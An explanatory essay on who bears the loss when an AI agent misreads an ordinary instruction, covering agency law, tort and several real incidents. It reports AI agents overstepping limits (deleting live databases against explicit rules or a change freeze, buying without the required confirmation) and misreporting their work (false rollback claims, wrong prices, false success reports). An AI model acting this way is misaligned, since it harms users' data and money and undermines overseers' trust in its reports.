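# Who pays when an AI agent acts on an ordinary person's instruction and causes a loss

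## The parties, the kinds of loss and three examples

An AI agent is software that uses tools to carry out tasks such as buying tickets, sending messages, deleting files, and turning appliances on and off. It runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, so a person with no technical training can give it a task in plain words. When a task goes wrong and costs money, liability law determines who bears the loss. That may be the person who gave the instruction, the company that offers the agent, the company that made the model, a seller, a bank, or a stranger who had no part in the task.

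In the United States, no single statute determines who pays. The rules come from agency law, contract statutes, payment law, consumer protection, product liability and negligence, and most of them are older than the technology. Judges have had little chance to apply them to AI agents. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a July 2026 summary of the English position, that few disputes over AI have reached the courts.

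In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called Dots, pay for things. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the wallet uses a payment token in place of the card details, and the user still reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A user who lets an agent spend $600 has not obviously agreed to whatever it buys with the money.

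### Who controls what

The user is the person who gives the instruction. Users control its wording, choose which accounts to connect and answer any confirmation questions, but they do not control the steps in between. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates the goal, which only the human sets, from the means, which the software selects and may revise.

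The deployer is the business that offers the AI agent to users, and it has more control over the agent than it appears to. A language model only produces text, so it cannot buy or delete anything by itself. When that text includes a request to use a tool, a separate program either runs the request or refuses it. The deployer normally sets up this program and so decides which tools the agent can use, how much the agent can spend, and when it must stop and ask. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists the usual controls: confirmation prompts, alerts, limits on purchase size, and logs of what the agent did and why.

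*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) uses this piece of engineering to argue that whoever was free to refuse an input is responsible for accepting it. The description of the engineering is useful, but the theory of blame is Burgess's own and applies rather too broadly. The user was also free to refuse the whole service, and Burgess gives the user the final responsibility for having used it.

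The model developer trained the model that the deployer uses, and so shaped how it responds to a vague request, including how readily it asks a question before acting. The developer can fix some risks more easily than anyone else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of prohibited content, which one change to the model can limit more reliably than dozens of safeguards in the products built on it.

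The deployer and developer are sometimes the same company, as with OpenAI and its Dots, but often they are not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents, all of which accept under-specified instructions and can be used without software engineering skill. Nearly all of them ran on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a flaw in one model can appear in many companies' products at once. A user who suffers a loss will struggle to tell who was at fault, because the researchers found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries.

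(European readers should watch the vocabulary. In the European Union's AI Act the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, which Reed and colleagues would call the user.)

The seller controls what the checkout page displays, which tickets are refundable, and whether buyers can review an order before paying. Sellers also try to control whether AI agents can use their sites at all. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, an AI agent from the company Perplexity that logged into shoppers' Amazon accounts at the shoppers' request. The case then went to the federal appeals court for the region, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. But a seller can only block an agent it recognises, and most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default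 that they are AI.

Banks and card companies become involved late. They can reverse a payment more easily than any other party, but they never see the person's instruction to the agent. They see only an amount, a merchant and a credential that passes their checks.

Last comes the stranger, a neighbour for instance, who controls nothing.

The parties in this chain who understand a risk are not always the ones who control it. Reed and colleagues write that developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while users know what they want done but may have no idea how the model fails. Deployers, often smaller and less technically able than the developers, adapt the model to the setting where the harm happens. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to control. The provider of the AI agent would be responsible for acts outside the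 user's authorisation, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. This is a suggestion for lawmakers, and no court is bound to follow it. It also leaves many losses unassigned, because the user overrode no warning and the agent did something that the wording of the instruction arguably covered.

### Why nobody can sue the software

An AI agent cannot be held liable for its mistakes because it lacks legal personality, which is the capacity to owe duties, own property and be a party to a lawsuit. People have legal personality, and so do companies, because legislatures gave it to them, but software does not. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, an AI agent "can owe nothing", so any duty must rest on someone else. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) likewise says that AI agents "are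 not human; they are tools."

A judgment against a program would also be worthless in practice, because the program has no money to pay it and would learn nothing from it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that liability disciplines human representatives because they can lose their assets, reputation and freedom, while software has none of these to lose.

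Companies have nevertheless tried to avoid claims by blaming the software. A Canadian airline argued before a tribunal that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for what its website told customers, including through the chatbot. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, rules out a related argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", though the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws denying AI legal personhood, and that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. The article objects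 that such laws are premature, but this hardly matters for a $620 plane ticket, because even without them no American court has a ready way to make a program pay.

Because an AI system has no legal personality, a company cannot shift blame to its software, but a claimant also loses the most direct way to hold the company liable. When a human employee carelessly injures someone at work, the employer pays even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and it requires a person who committed the wrong. Whittaker reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led panel, therefore concluded in a July 2026 statement on English law and AI that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. A claimant must instead base the claim on something that the company itself did, promised or sold.

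### How a loss moves from one person to another

By default, the person who suffers a loss bears it. If a tree falls on a parked car, the car's owner pays for the damage unless there is a reason to make someone else pay. This default makes sense because lawsuits are expensive, and using one to move money from one blameless person to another brings no overall benefit. Anyone who wants to shift a loss must therefore find a legal rule that shifts it. When the loss is small, the expense of suing can be enough to prevent a claim, since few people will pay a lawyer to recover $620.

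A contract can shift a loss only between the people who made it. A deployer that promises to refund mistaken purchases has taken on that loss, while one whose terms hold the user responsible for every mistake has tried to leave it with the user. When an AI agent makes a purchase, it can also be unclear whether the user has a contract with the seller at all. In agency law, that depends on authority, the power of one party to bind another. The user will have agreements with the deployer and the bank, but often none with a separate model developer. Cheong and colleagues observe that users have no contractual link to most of the companies that shape an AI agent's behaviour.

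Tort, the law of civil wrongs, does not require an agreement between the parties, so it is the natural route for strangers seeking compensation. Most tort claims rest on negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and this caused harm. A smaller group rests on strict liability, where the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must prove something else, such as a defect in a product.

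Statutes can shift a loss even when nobody promised to cover it or was at fault. American payment law, for instance, limits how much account holders lose to unauthorized transfers. Statutes can also override the parties' agreement, which matters when one party wrote it and the other tapped "accept".

The party that pays the victim may not be the one that bears the loss in the end. A bank that refunds its customer will usually try to recover the money from the seller, and the seller may then try to recover it from someone else.

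### What kind of loss it is

Lawyers sort losses by kind because different rules apply to each, sometimes drastically different ones. Personal injury is harm to a body. Property damage is harm to a physical thing, such as a ceiling or a carpet. Pure economic loss is money lost without any injury or property damage causing it, and American courts often bar its recovery in tort. For example, when a shop floods, the owner's lost sales are not pure economic loss because they result from property damage. But a shopkeeper across the street who loses sales because the road is closed has suffered pure economic loss, even if she loses the same amount.

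Lost data is hard to classify under this scheme. When software erases a folder, the laptop is physically undamaged, which suggests that the loss is only financial. But the owner no longer has something they had before, which people would ordinarily describe as damage to property. The classification can depend on the statute, the court, and whether the files were private or for business.

### Three cases

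*The wrong Portland.* A user in Chicago types "Book me a cheap flight to Portland for the wedding." The wedding is in Maine. The AI agent buys a $620 non-refundable ticket to Portland, Oregon.

The loss is purely economic, with no injury or property damage, and all of it is the user's. The airline has been paid and is ready to fly the passenger to Oregon. The loss includes the extra cost of buying a ticket to Maine late, but not the ticket's full price, since the user would have had to buy one anyway. Nobody else loses anything at first, but if the user gets the $620 back, the airline, the bank or the deployer will be short by that amount. Much will depend on what the user saw before the payment went through. A wallet like the one Steele describes would have shown the item and the total on a screen, but the destination may have appeared as "Portland, OR" or only as "Portland".

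*The deleted files.* A self-employed bookkeeper tells an AI agent, "Free up space on my laptop." The agent deletes the largest folders, which contain ten years of family photographs and a client's invoices, and empties the trash. A recovery firm recovers the files for $3,000.

Here the user's own loss is the $3,000 bill plus the value of any photographs that come back corrupted, which matter to the family but are very hard to price. The harm to others falls on the client, which cannot chase its customers for payment while the invoices are missing. Some of those customers may never pay. The client has a contract with the bookkeeper but probably none with the deployer or the developer. The laptop holds both personal and work files, so the bookkeeper is a consumer with respect to the photographs and a business with respect to the invoices, and the $3,000 bill covers both.

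*The cold house.* In January a family leaves for a week and tells the AI agent that runs their home devices, "Turn everything off while we're away." The agent turns off the lights, the television and the heating. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water runs into the flat below, where it does $12,000 of damage.

The family's own losses are a plumber's bill and a ruined floor. The neighbour's $12,000 loss is clearly property damage. If the neighbour has to stay in a hotel while the flat dries out, that bill isn't pure economic loss, because it follows from the damage. The neighbour gave no instruction, accepted no terms of service and could not have known that an AI agent was running the heating upstairs. Without a contract to rely on, the neighbour can still seek compensation from the family, the deployer, the model developer and perhaps the maker of the thermostat. If the family pays, the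 $12,000 becomes its own loss, which it may then try to recover from the companies whose terms it accepted.

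## How an ordinary instruction turns into a loss

An AI agent usually causes a loss only after several failures in a row. The instruction leaves something out and the model fills the gap wrongly. The agent has enough access to act on its guess, nobody stops it, and nobody can reverse what it did. If any one of these had gone differently, there would often be no loss. Different parties control different steps, so disputes about who should pay are partly about which step failed.

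### What the instruction leaves out

People leave things out of instructions because they expect the listener to fill them in. Most neighbours asked in January to "turn everything off while we're away" would leave the heating on low.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how AI agents perform when they have to fill in parts of an instruction. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then blurred or removed the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (the limits on what the agent may do). They tested five models, each with four different control programs, in 20,160 runs. Task completion fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as often as they did with complete instructions, but their compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points.

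The bookkeeper's laptop and the cold house both fit the second pattern, in which the agent does the job and the user later discovers the loss. The 73-point figure needs careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues also counted violations of limits that nobody had told the agent about, and no agent could have guessed all of them. That is a harsh way to grade software, but it is fairly close to the user's position, since the pipe bursts whether or not anyone told the agent about it.

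The user could have prevented these losses by giving a more detailed instruction. In the Portland case, adding "Maine" would have been enough. The other two losses would have been harder to prevent this way. To write a safe instruction, the bookkeeper would have needed to know which folders were the largest and that the agent might treat family photographs as clutter. Deployers also encourage short instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the launch page for an early AI agent that worked through a web browser, told users to "simply describe the task" and said that Operator could handle the rest. A deployer that tells users this will find it awkward to argue later that they should have given more detail.

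### How the model fills the gap

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask a question, stop, or guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that coding agents often guess. The researchers gave agents 2,208 instructions for running software systems, varying how clearly each one stated the action, the object and the stakes, and switched off confirmation prompts. When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and the program around it.

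Vagueness about the object caused the most harm. When the instruction identified the object exactly, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 9% were. The agents could see several possible matches, picked a plausible one and went ahead. The same mistake can leave a traveller with an unwanted ticket to Oregon. Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs where a mistake would spread to shared or live systems and 65.5% where it would stay contained.

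Some agents ask the user questions far more often than others. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the configuration, though some of the instructions were clear and needed no question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used only incomplete instructions, for office tasks, and gave each model a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time an agent may already have bought or deleted something. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports the same tendency to proceed without asking, including one test in which agents made up missing details.

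The model developer has the most direct control over this step, because it can train a model to ask clarifying questions. Just telling the model to ask doesn't work well. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told to ask either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. The paper instead proposes a training method that rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer.

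The deployer also has some control over how often an agent asks questions. Ji and colleagues ran the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, inside two programs. It asked questions in 31.8% of runs in one and 10.5% in the other. The researchers suspect it asked more often in the first because that program made asking an obvious option.

Asking questions doesn't prevent every failure, however. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had fully answered every question the agents asked, the agents would have completed much of the unfinished work but still violated most of the same constraints. Presumably an agent that doesn't notice a constraint has no reason to ask about it. The family's AI agent might well ask whether "everything" includes the fridge but never ask about the pipes.

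### What the agent can reach

An agent's wrong guess does harm only if the agent has the access to act on it. The best-documented case of an agent with too much access involves PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments.

On April 24, 2026, the company's AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a practice copy of the company's systems. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single delete command to Railway, which hosted the data. The command erased the live database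 and the backups stored alongside it in about nine seconds.

The agent was working under written rules against destructive commands, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. But the token it found could delete any volume in the account, including the live one. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and, according to Crane, did not know it could do anything else. Crane concluded that written rules are "advisory, not enforcing", since they only make an action less likely. The deletion would have been impossible if the token had not had permission to delete volumes.

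Several parties could have prevented the loss at this step. PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read. Cursor could have blocked the command, as its marketing suggested it would. Railway could have limited the token's powers or asked for confirmation. Railway's role is disputed. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers, but the company's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists more limited tokens that PocketOS could have chosen. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work needed.

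In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing it, also had the access to make a change its user had forbidden. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, and Analytics India Magazine reports that a file of directions for the agent read "No more changes without explicit permission." The agent deleted his live database anyway. A newsletter, Leo's Lightbulbs, reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

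Lemkin's instruction was about as clear as it could be, so this loss can't be blamed on vagueness. The agent could still change live data during the freeze, and only Replit was in a good position to remove that access, which it did after the deletion. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation between the test and live databases, along with a mode in which the agent can only plan.

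### Whether anyone has to approve

A confirmation prompt gives the user a last chance to catch a mistake, but only if the prompt appears. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave Operator his address and told it to look for the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver. His column, *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), gives an unusually complete account of a small loss.

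Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to the delivery service Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app showed a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip, a priority charge and other fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler had logged in to his grocery accounts so Operator could search them, without thinking about the cards saved there.

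OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, but it didn't ask. OpenAI admitted the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The wording suggests that sending the confirmation request was left at least partly to the model. A deployer can avoid this by having the payment system block every payment until the user approves it.

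When prompts do appear, people still approve many actions they shouldn't. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action, and took roughly eight seconds per decision. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the request and refused about 6% of those the task required.

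Another group set general rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when asked. No real money was at stake, which may have made everyone careless, but people using real agents also have reasons to click quickly.

Anthropic reports, as Ji and colleagues note, that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most of the actions may have been fine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from software practitioners, who described becoming less careful over time and clicking through prompts they had seen before, even though they know what the commands mean.

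The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had auto-approved the agent's actions, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that prompts without context leave users "essentially guessing". The bookkeeper would probably approve "Delete 3 folders?" but refuse "Permanently delete 11,000 family photographs?" The deployer writes the prompt, which matters when the deployer later offers a record of the user's click as proof that the user took the risk.

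### Whether anyone can undo it

Some actions are easy to reverse if the company holding the money or data has planned for it. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours, but when a program sent the same command, the volume was deleted at once.

Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer made this mistake. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume by command and asked for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. There's no sign that an AI agent was involved.

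Crane fared better, though at first he had only a three-month-old backup, and his customers had no record of bookings for people arriving on a Saturday to collect cars. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups for every customer. That makes the answer on the forum harder to understand, and it means the size of a loss can depend on how hard the host looks for a backup. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Had the delay been in place a week earlier, PocketOS would have had only a brief disruption.

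Lemkin's data was also recovered, although the agent had told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reversed database changes. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces part of an interview with Masad, credits Replit. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs adds that Replit gave him a refund. The eggs arrived, and Fowler's column mentions no refund.

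An undo window helps only if the user learns of the mistake in time, and AI agents' accounts of their own mistakes are unreliable. Operator reported its purchase as $19.68. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Cursor's listed the rules it had broken in what Crane calls a confession. The record of commands is much better evidence of what went wrong than these explanations, because a language model will write a plausible explanation for almost anything when asked.

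AI agents also gave false reports in a wider test. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage, a chat server and broad control of their own machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases of failure and five in which the agents largely resisted, for example by refusing to forge an email. In several of the failures, an agent reported success when the job was not done. At another person's request, one agent disabled its owner's email setup to protect that person's secret, and reported that the secret had been deleted. The owner found the message containing it still in his mailbox.

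The researchers were looking for weaknesses in early software, so eleven out of sixteen should not be read as a failure rate. The study also shows that someone other than the user may set off a loss. Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault for what happened to the email account: the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software that gave the agent such broad powers, or the company that trained the model.

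### When the user is not a software company

PocketOS was a software company, which affects what we can learn from its case about ordinary users. Crane chose the model, wrote project rules for it and had a token stored in a file. He could understand the command that destroyed his data and publicly explain what was wrong with Railway's design. He notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and contacted a lawyer.

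The bookkeeper can do very little of this. A layperson doesn't choose between kinds of token and may not know that tokens exist. They connect an account, accept the default settings and type a sentence. They therefore make fewer decisions they could be blamed for, and the deployer controls more of the chain. The damage is also worse, because they are less likely to have a separate backup or to know that a 48-hour window is closing. Abdelwahab acknowledges that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an AI agent, and that their experience varies much more than Railway planned for when it was building for engineers.

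The measurements have the same bias. Ji and colleagues tested how agents run software systems, and Huang and colleagues tested computer tasks with checkable results. Neither tested tasks involving flights or thermostats. Yan studied the right people, but in a simulation. The direction of the results probably carries over to household tasks, but the percentages may not.

Of the three incidents, Fowler's egg purchase is the closest to an ordinary user's loss. Even he could reconstruct only some of what Operator had done. He got an explanation from OpenAI after contacting it for a column in a national newspaper, an option most people who lose $31.43 don't have.

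## Agency law: when the user or the deployer is bound

Agency law determines when one person's act binds another. It developed for people who send others to buy, sell and sign on their behalf, so it would resolve most of the Portland case if the wedding guest had asked a human assistant to book the flight. It resolves much less when an AI agent makes the booking, because American law does not recognise a program as anybody's legal agent. The rules still matter because courts and scholars keep borrowing from them.

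Most of the American rules appear in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts and state legislatures rely heavily on the Restatement, though it isn't binding.

### How an assistant binds the person who sent them

A legal agent has actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants at the moment they act. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then takes a phone call before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. Because the boss stressed urgency and didn't mention cost, the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive service, even if the boss dislikes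 the bill.

A principal who gives an unclear instruction therefore bears the cost of a reasonable misreading. The rule exists to protect the seller, though it seems hard on someone who wanted to go to Maine. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could disown their representatives' purchases, they would keep the good bargains and cancel the bad ones, and sellers could never rely on a representative.

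English law has long had a similar rule. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from Mauritius in a letter that could mean either a single cargo or several shipments. His agents there shipped about 400 tons, and he refused it. The House of Lords held him to the purchase because the letter allowed both readings and the agents had honestly followed one of them. The agents could not have checked quickly, since a letter to Mauritius took weeks. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the Court of Appeal added that someone who faces an obvious ambiguity and has time to check may have to ask before relying on their own reading.

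If the assistant knew nothing about the wedding, it was arguably reasonable to read "Portland" as Portland, Oregon, which is much the larger city. But people often confuse the two Portlands, and asking "Which one?" takes a few seconds. If the assistant had seen an invitation with a Maine address, the reading was plainly unreasonable.

If the assistant read the instruction reasonably, the user owes the airline the fare and has no claim against the assistant. An assistant who paid with their own card can demand the $620 from the user, because a principal must reimburse a legal agent for authorised expenses.

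### When the reading was unreasonable

An assistant who has the invitation to Maine but books a flight to Oregon has no actual authority to make that booking. The user may still have to pay the airline, either because the assistant had apparent authority or because the user ratified the booking.

Apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believed because of something the principal did. A company that gives an employee the title of purchasing manager can't refuse to pay a supplier because of a private spending limit that the supplier never heard about. In the Portland case, the user handed over a login and a saved card, and a booking for one seat to Oregon would not make any airline suspicious. (A booking for 200 seats might.)

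The doctrine fits online purchases awkwardly, though, because it assumes the seller knew it was dealing with a representative. An airline that receives a booking in the user's name, from the user's account, probably thinks it is dealing with the user. A court could reach the same result through the ordinary contract rule that holds people to what they appear to agree to, or through the statutes on electronic agents.

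Ratification means approving an unauthorised act afterwards, by words or by conduct. A wedding guest who reads the confirmation, notices "Oregon" and exchanges the ticket for airline credit has probably ratified the purchase. Ratification requires knowledge of the important facts, so a guest who never opened the email has not ratified it. Ratification also covers the whole transaction or none of it. If a human shopper had made Fowler's unauthorised egg purchase, a customer who knew the full bill and cooked the eggs could hardly refuse to pay the priority charge. Silence can also count as ratification when a person who objected would be expected to say so, so a user who discovers a mistake is safer objecting quickly.

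When a human assistant misreads an instruction and the airline can hold the user to the purchase, the user can sue the assistant for the loss, because a legal agent owes the principal care and must stay within the authority given. If the user neither authorised nor ratified the purchase and there was no apparent authority, the airline must seek compensation from the assistant instead, since anyone who claims to act for another implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. In both cases, the assistant bears the loss if they can pay.

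### An employer's liability

Different rules apply when the legal agent injures someone or damages property. An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, and a customer who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor depends largely on who controls how the work is done.

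Suppose the family with the cold house had hired a house-sitting firm, and one of its employees had carelessly switched off the heating. The neighbour could claim the $12,000 from the firm without showing that the firm itself did anything wrong. The family would usually not be liable in this way, because it chose the result but left the method to the firm. An AI agent's user is in much the same position as the family, and its deployer as the firm, since the user states a goal and the deployer sets the tools and permissions.

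The comparison between an AI agent and an employee fails because vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer. The tests for the scope of employment don't carry over well either. *Agents Aren't Agents* (Cheong et al.) explains that courts ask, for example, whether the employee was drunk or pursuing a private purpose. These questions don't apply to software. The paper concludes that, if the doctrine did apply, it would be natural to treat every malfunction as within the scope of employment and hold the provider fully responsible.

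### Why a program is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, a principal and a legal agent must both agree to the relationship, which a program cannot do. According to a comment in the Restatement, computer programs can be neither principals nor legal agents, and are "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. This applies even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

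One response is to treat the AI agent as a tool and everything it does as the user's own act, as if the user had clicked the button. This approach is simple and protects the airline, but it treats the user more harshly than agency law would. A human assistant who ignores the Maine wedding invitation when booking the flight exceeds their authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the user is left with contract law's rules on mistake. It is also unclear whose tool the AI agent is, because the wedding guest uses it to book a flight and the deployer uses it to run a business.

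The alternative is to apply agency rules by analogy and ask what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from the same words and information. This restores a limit on what the software can do in the user's name, but a court would have to decide whether to treat the software as knowing everything it could have searched. An AI agent connected to the user's email could have found the invitation in a second, whereas nobody would expect a human assistant to have read ten years of the boss's mail.

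The larger problem with the analogy is that an AI agent cannot be sued. Suppose a court finds that the agent's reading of the instruction was unreasonable but that the airline was entitled to rely on the booking. The user must then pay the airline. A user who had relied on a human assistant could recover the money from the assistant, but a user who relied on an AI agent bears the loss unless some company is liable in the assistant's place.

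### Which company could take the assistant's place

Cheong and colleagues argue that the only plausible option is for the company providing the service to be the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. They also consider whether the AI agent could be a subagent, someone a legal agent appoints to do part of the work. They reject this because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the legal agent who appointed them. An AI agent has no assets, and the developer's instructions override the user's.

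This would give the user a defendant with money, but a company becomes the user's legal agent only if it agrees to act for the user and under the user's control, and its terms can deny that it has agreed. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that providers can use contracts to narrow their duties. Their proposal also doesn't help the user when the misreading was reasonable, because a legal agent who makes a reasonable misreading has done nothing wrong, so the user bears the $620 loss.

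In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that because much of the law depends on intention, which software lacks, a company might escape liability by replacing people with programs. They would have the law either presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable results of their actions or judge them by objective standards such as reasonable care, with people and companies responsible for any failure. Desai and Riedl object that this language encourages readers to credit software with human capacities, though they concede that Ayres and Balkin ultimately say software has no intentions. A more serious objection, for deciding who pays, is that an objective standard specifies how careful someone must be without identifying that person. It could be the user, the deployer or the model developer.

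Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems, such as the gap between the information an AI agent has and what its user can see. Kolt concludes that the usual remedies, including incentives and penalties, have no simple equivalent for software, and turns to broader principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Desai and Riedl make the best objection, which is that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and leaves out third parties such as the airline, so the paper can't settle whether the airline keeps the $620.

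Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a specification for engineers. Software should stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and report what it has done, and programmers can build much of this in. They emphasize the interfaces through which programs exchange data, arguing that an AI agent cannot buy anything unless the seller cooperates. But Perplexity's AI agent got into Amazon's store even though Amazon had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block the agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's account of the resulting case. A specification also gives no legal claim to someone whose AI agent didn't meet it.

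### When the software speaks for a company

Courts have found it easier to hold a company responsible when its software addresses the public on its behalf. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on its website said that the airline did not give the discount after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

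Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and also that the airline wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", as Desai and Riedl report. The second argument is a strange reading of agency law, under which a company is generally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

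In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) generalizes from such cases, arguing that AI agents are the agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. *Moffatt* is weak support for this because the decision binds no other court and depended on the airline's own carelessness. The chatbot also represented the seller, whereas the AI agent in the Portland case acts for the buyer. A closer parallel to *Moffatt* would be a case where a deployer's AI agent buys a ticket to Oregon but tells the user "Your flight to Maine is booked." A user who missed the airline's cancellation deadline because of that message would have a claim much like Moffatt's.

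A German ruling goes further than *Moffatt* in treating the software's words as the company's own. On May 28, 2026, the regional court in Munich held Google directly liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. The summaries were Google's own content, according to the headnotes of the judgment, LG München I (2026), so Google could not use the legal protections for search engines and for companies that host other people's material. The court reasoned that the summaries used their own wording and contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as search results would have left the publishers without a remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves,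 as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports.

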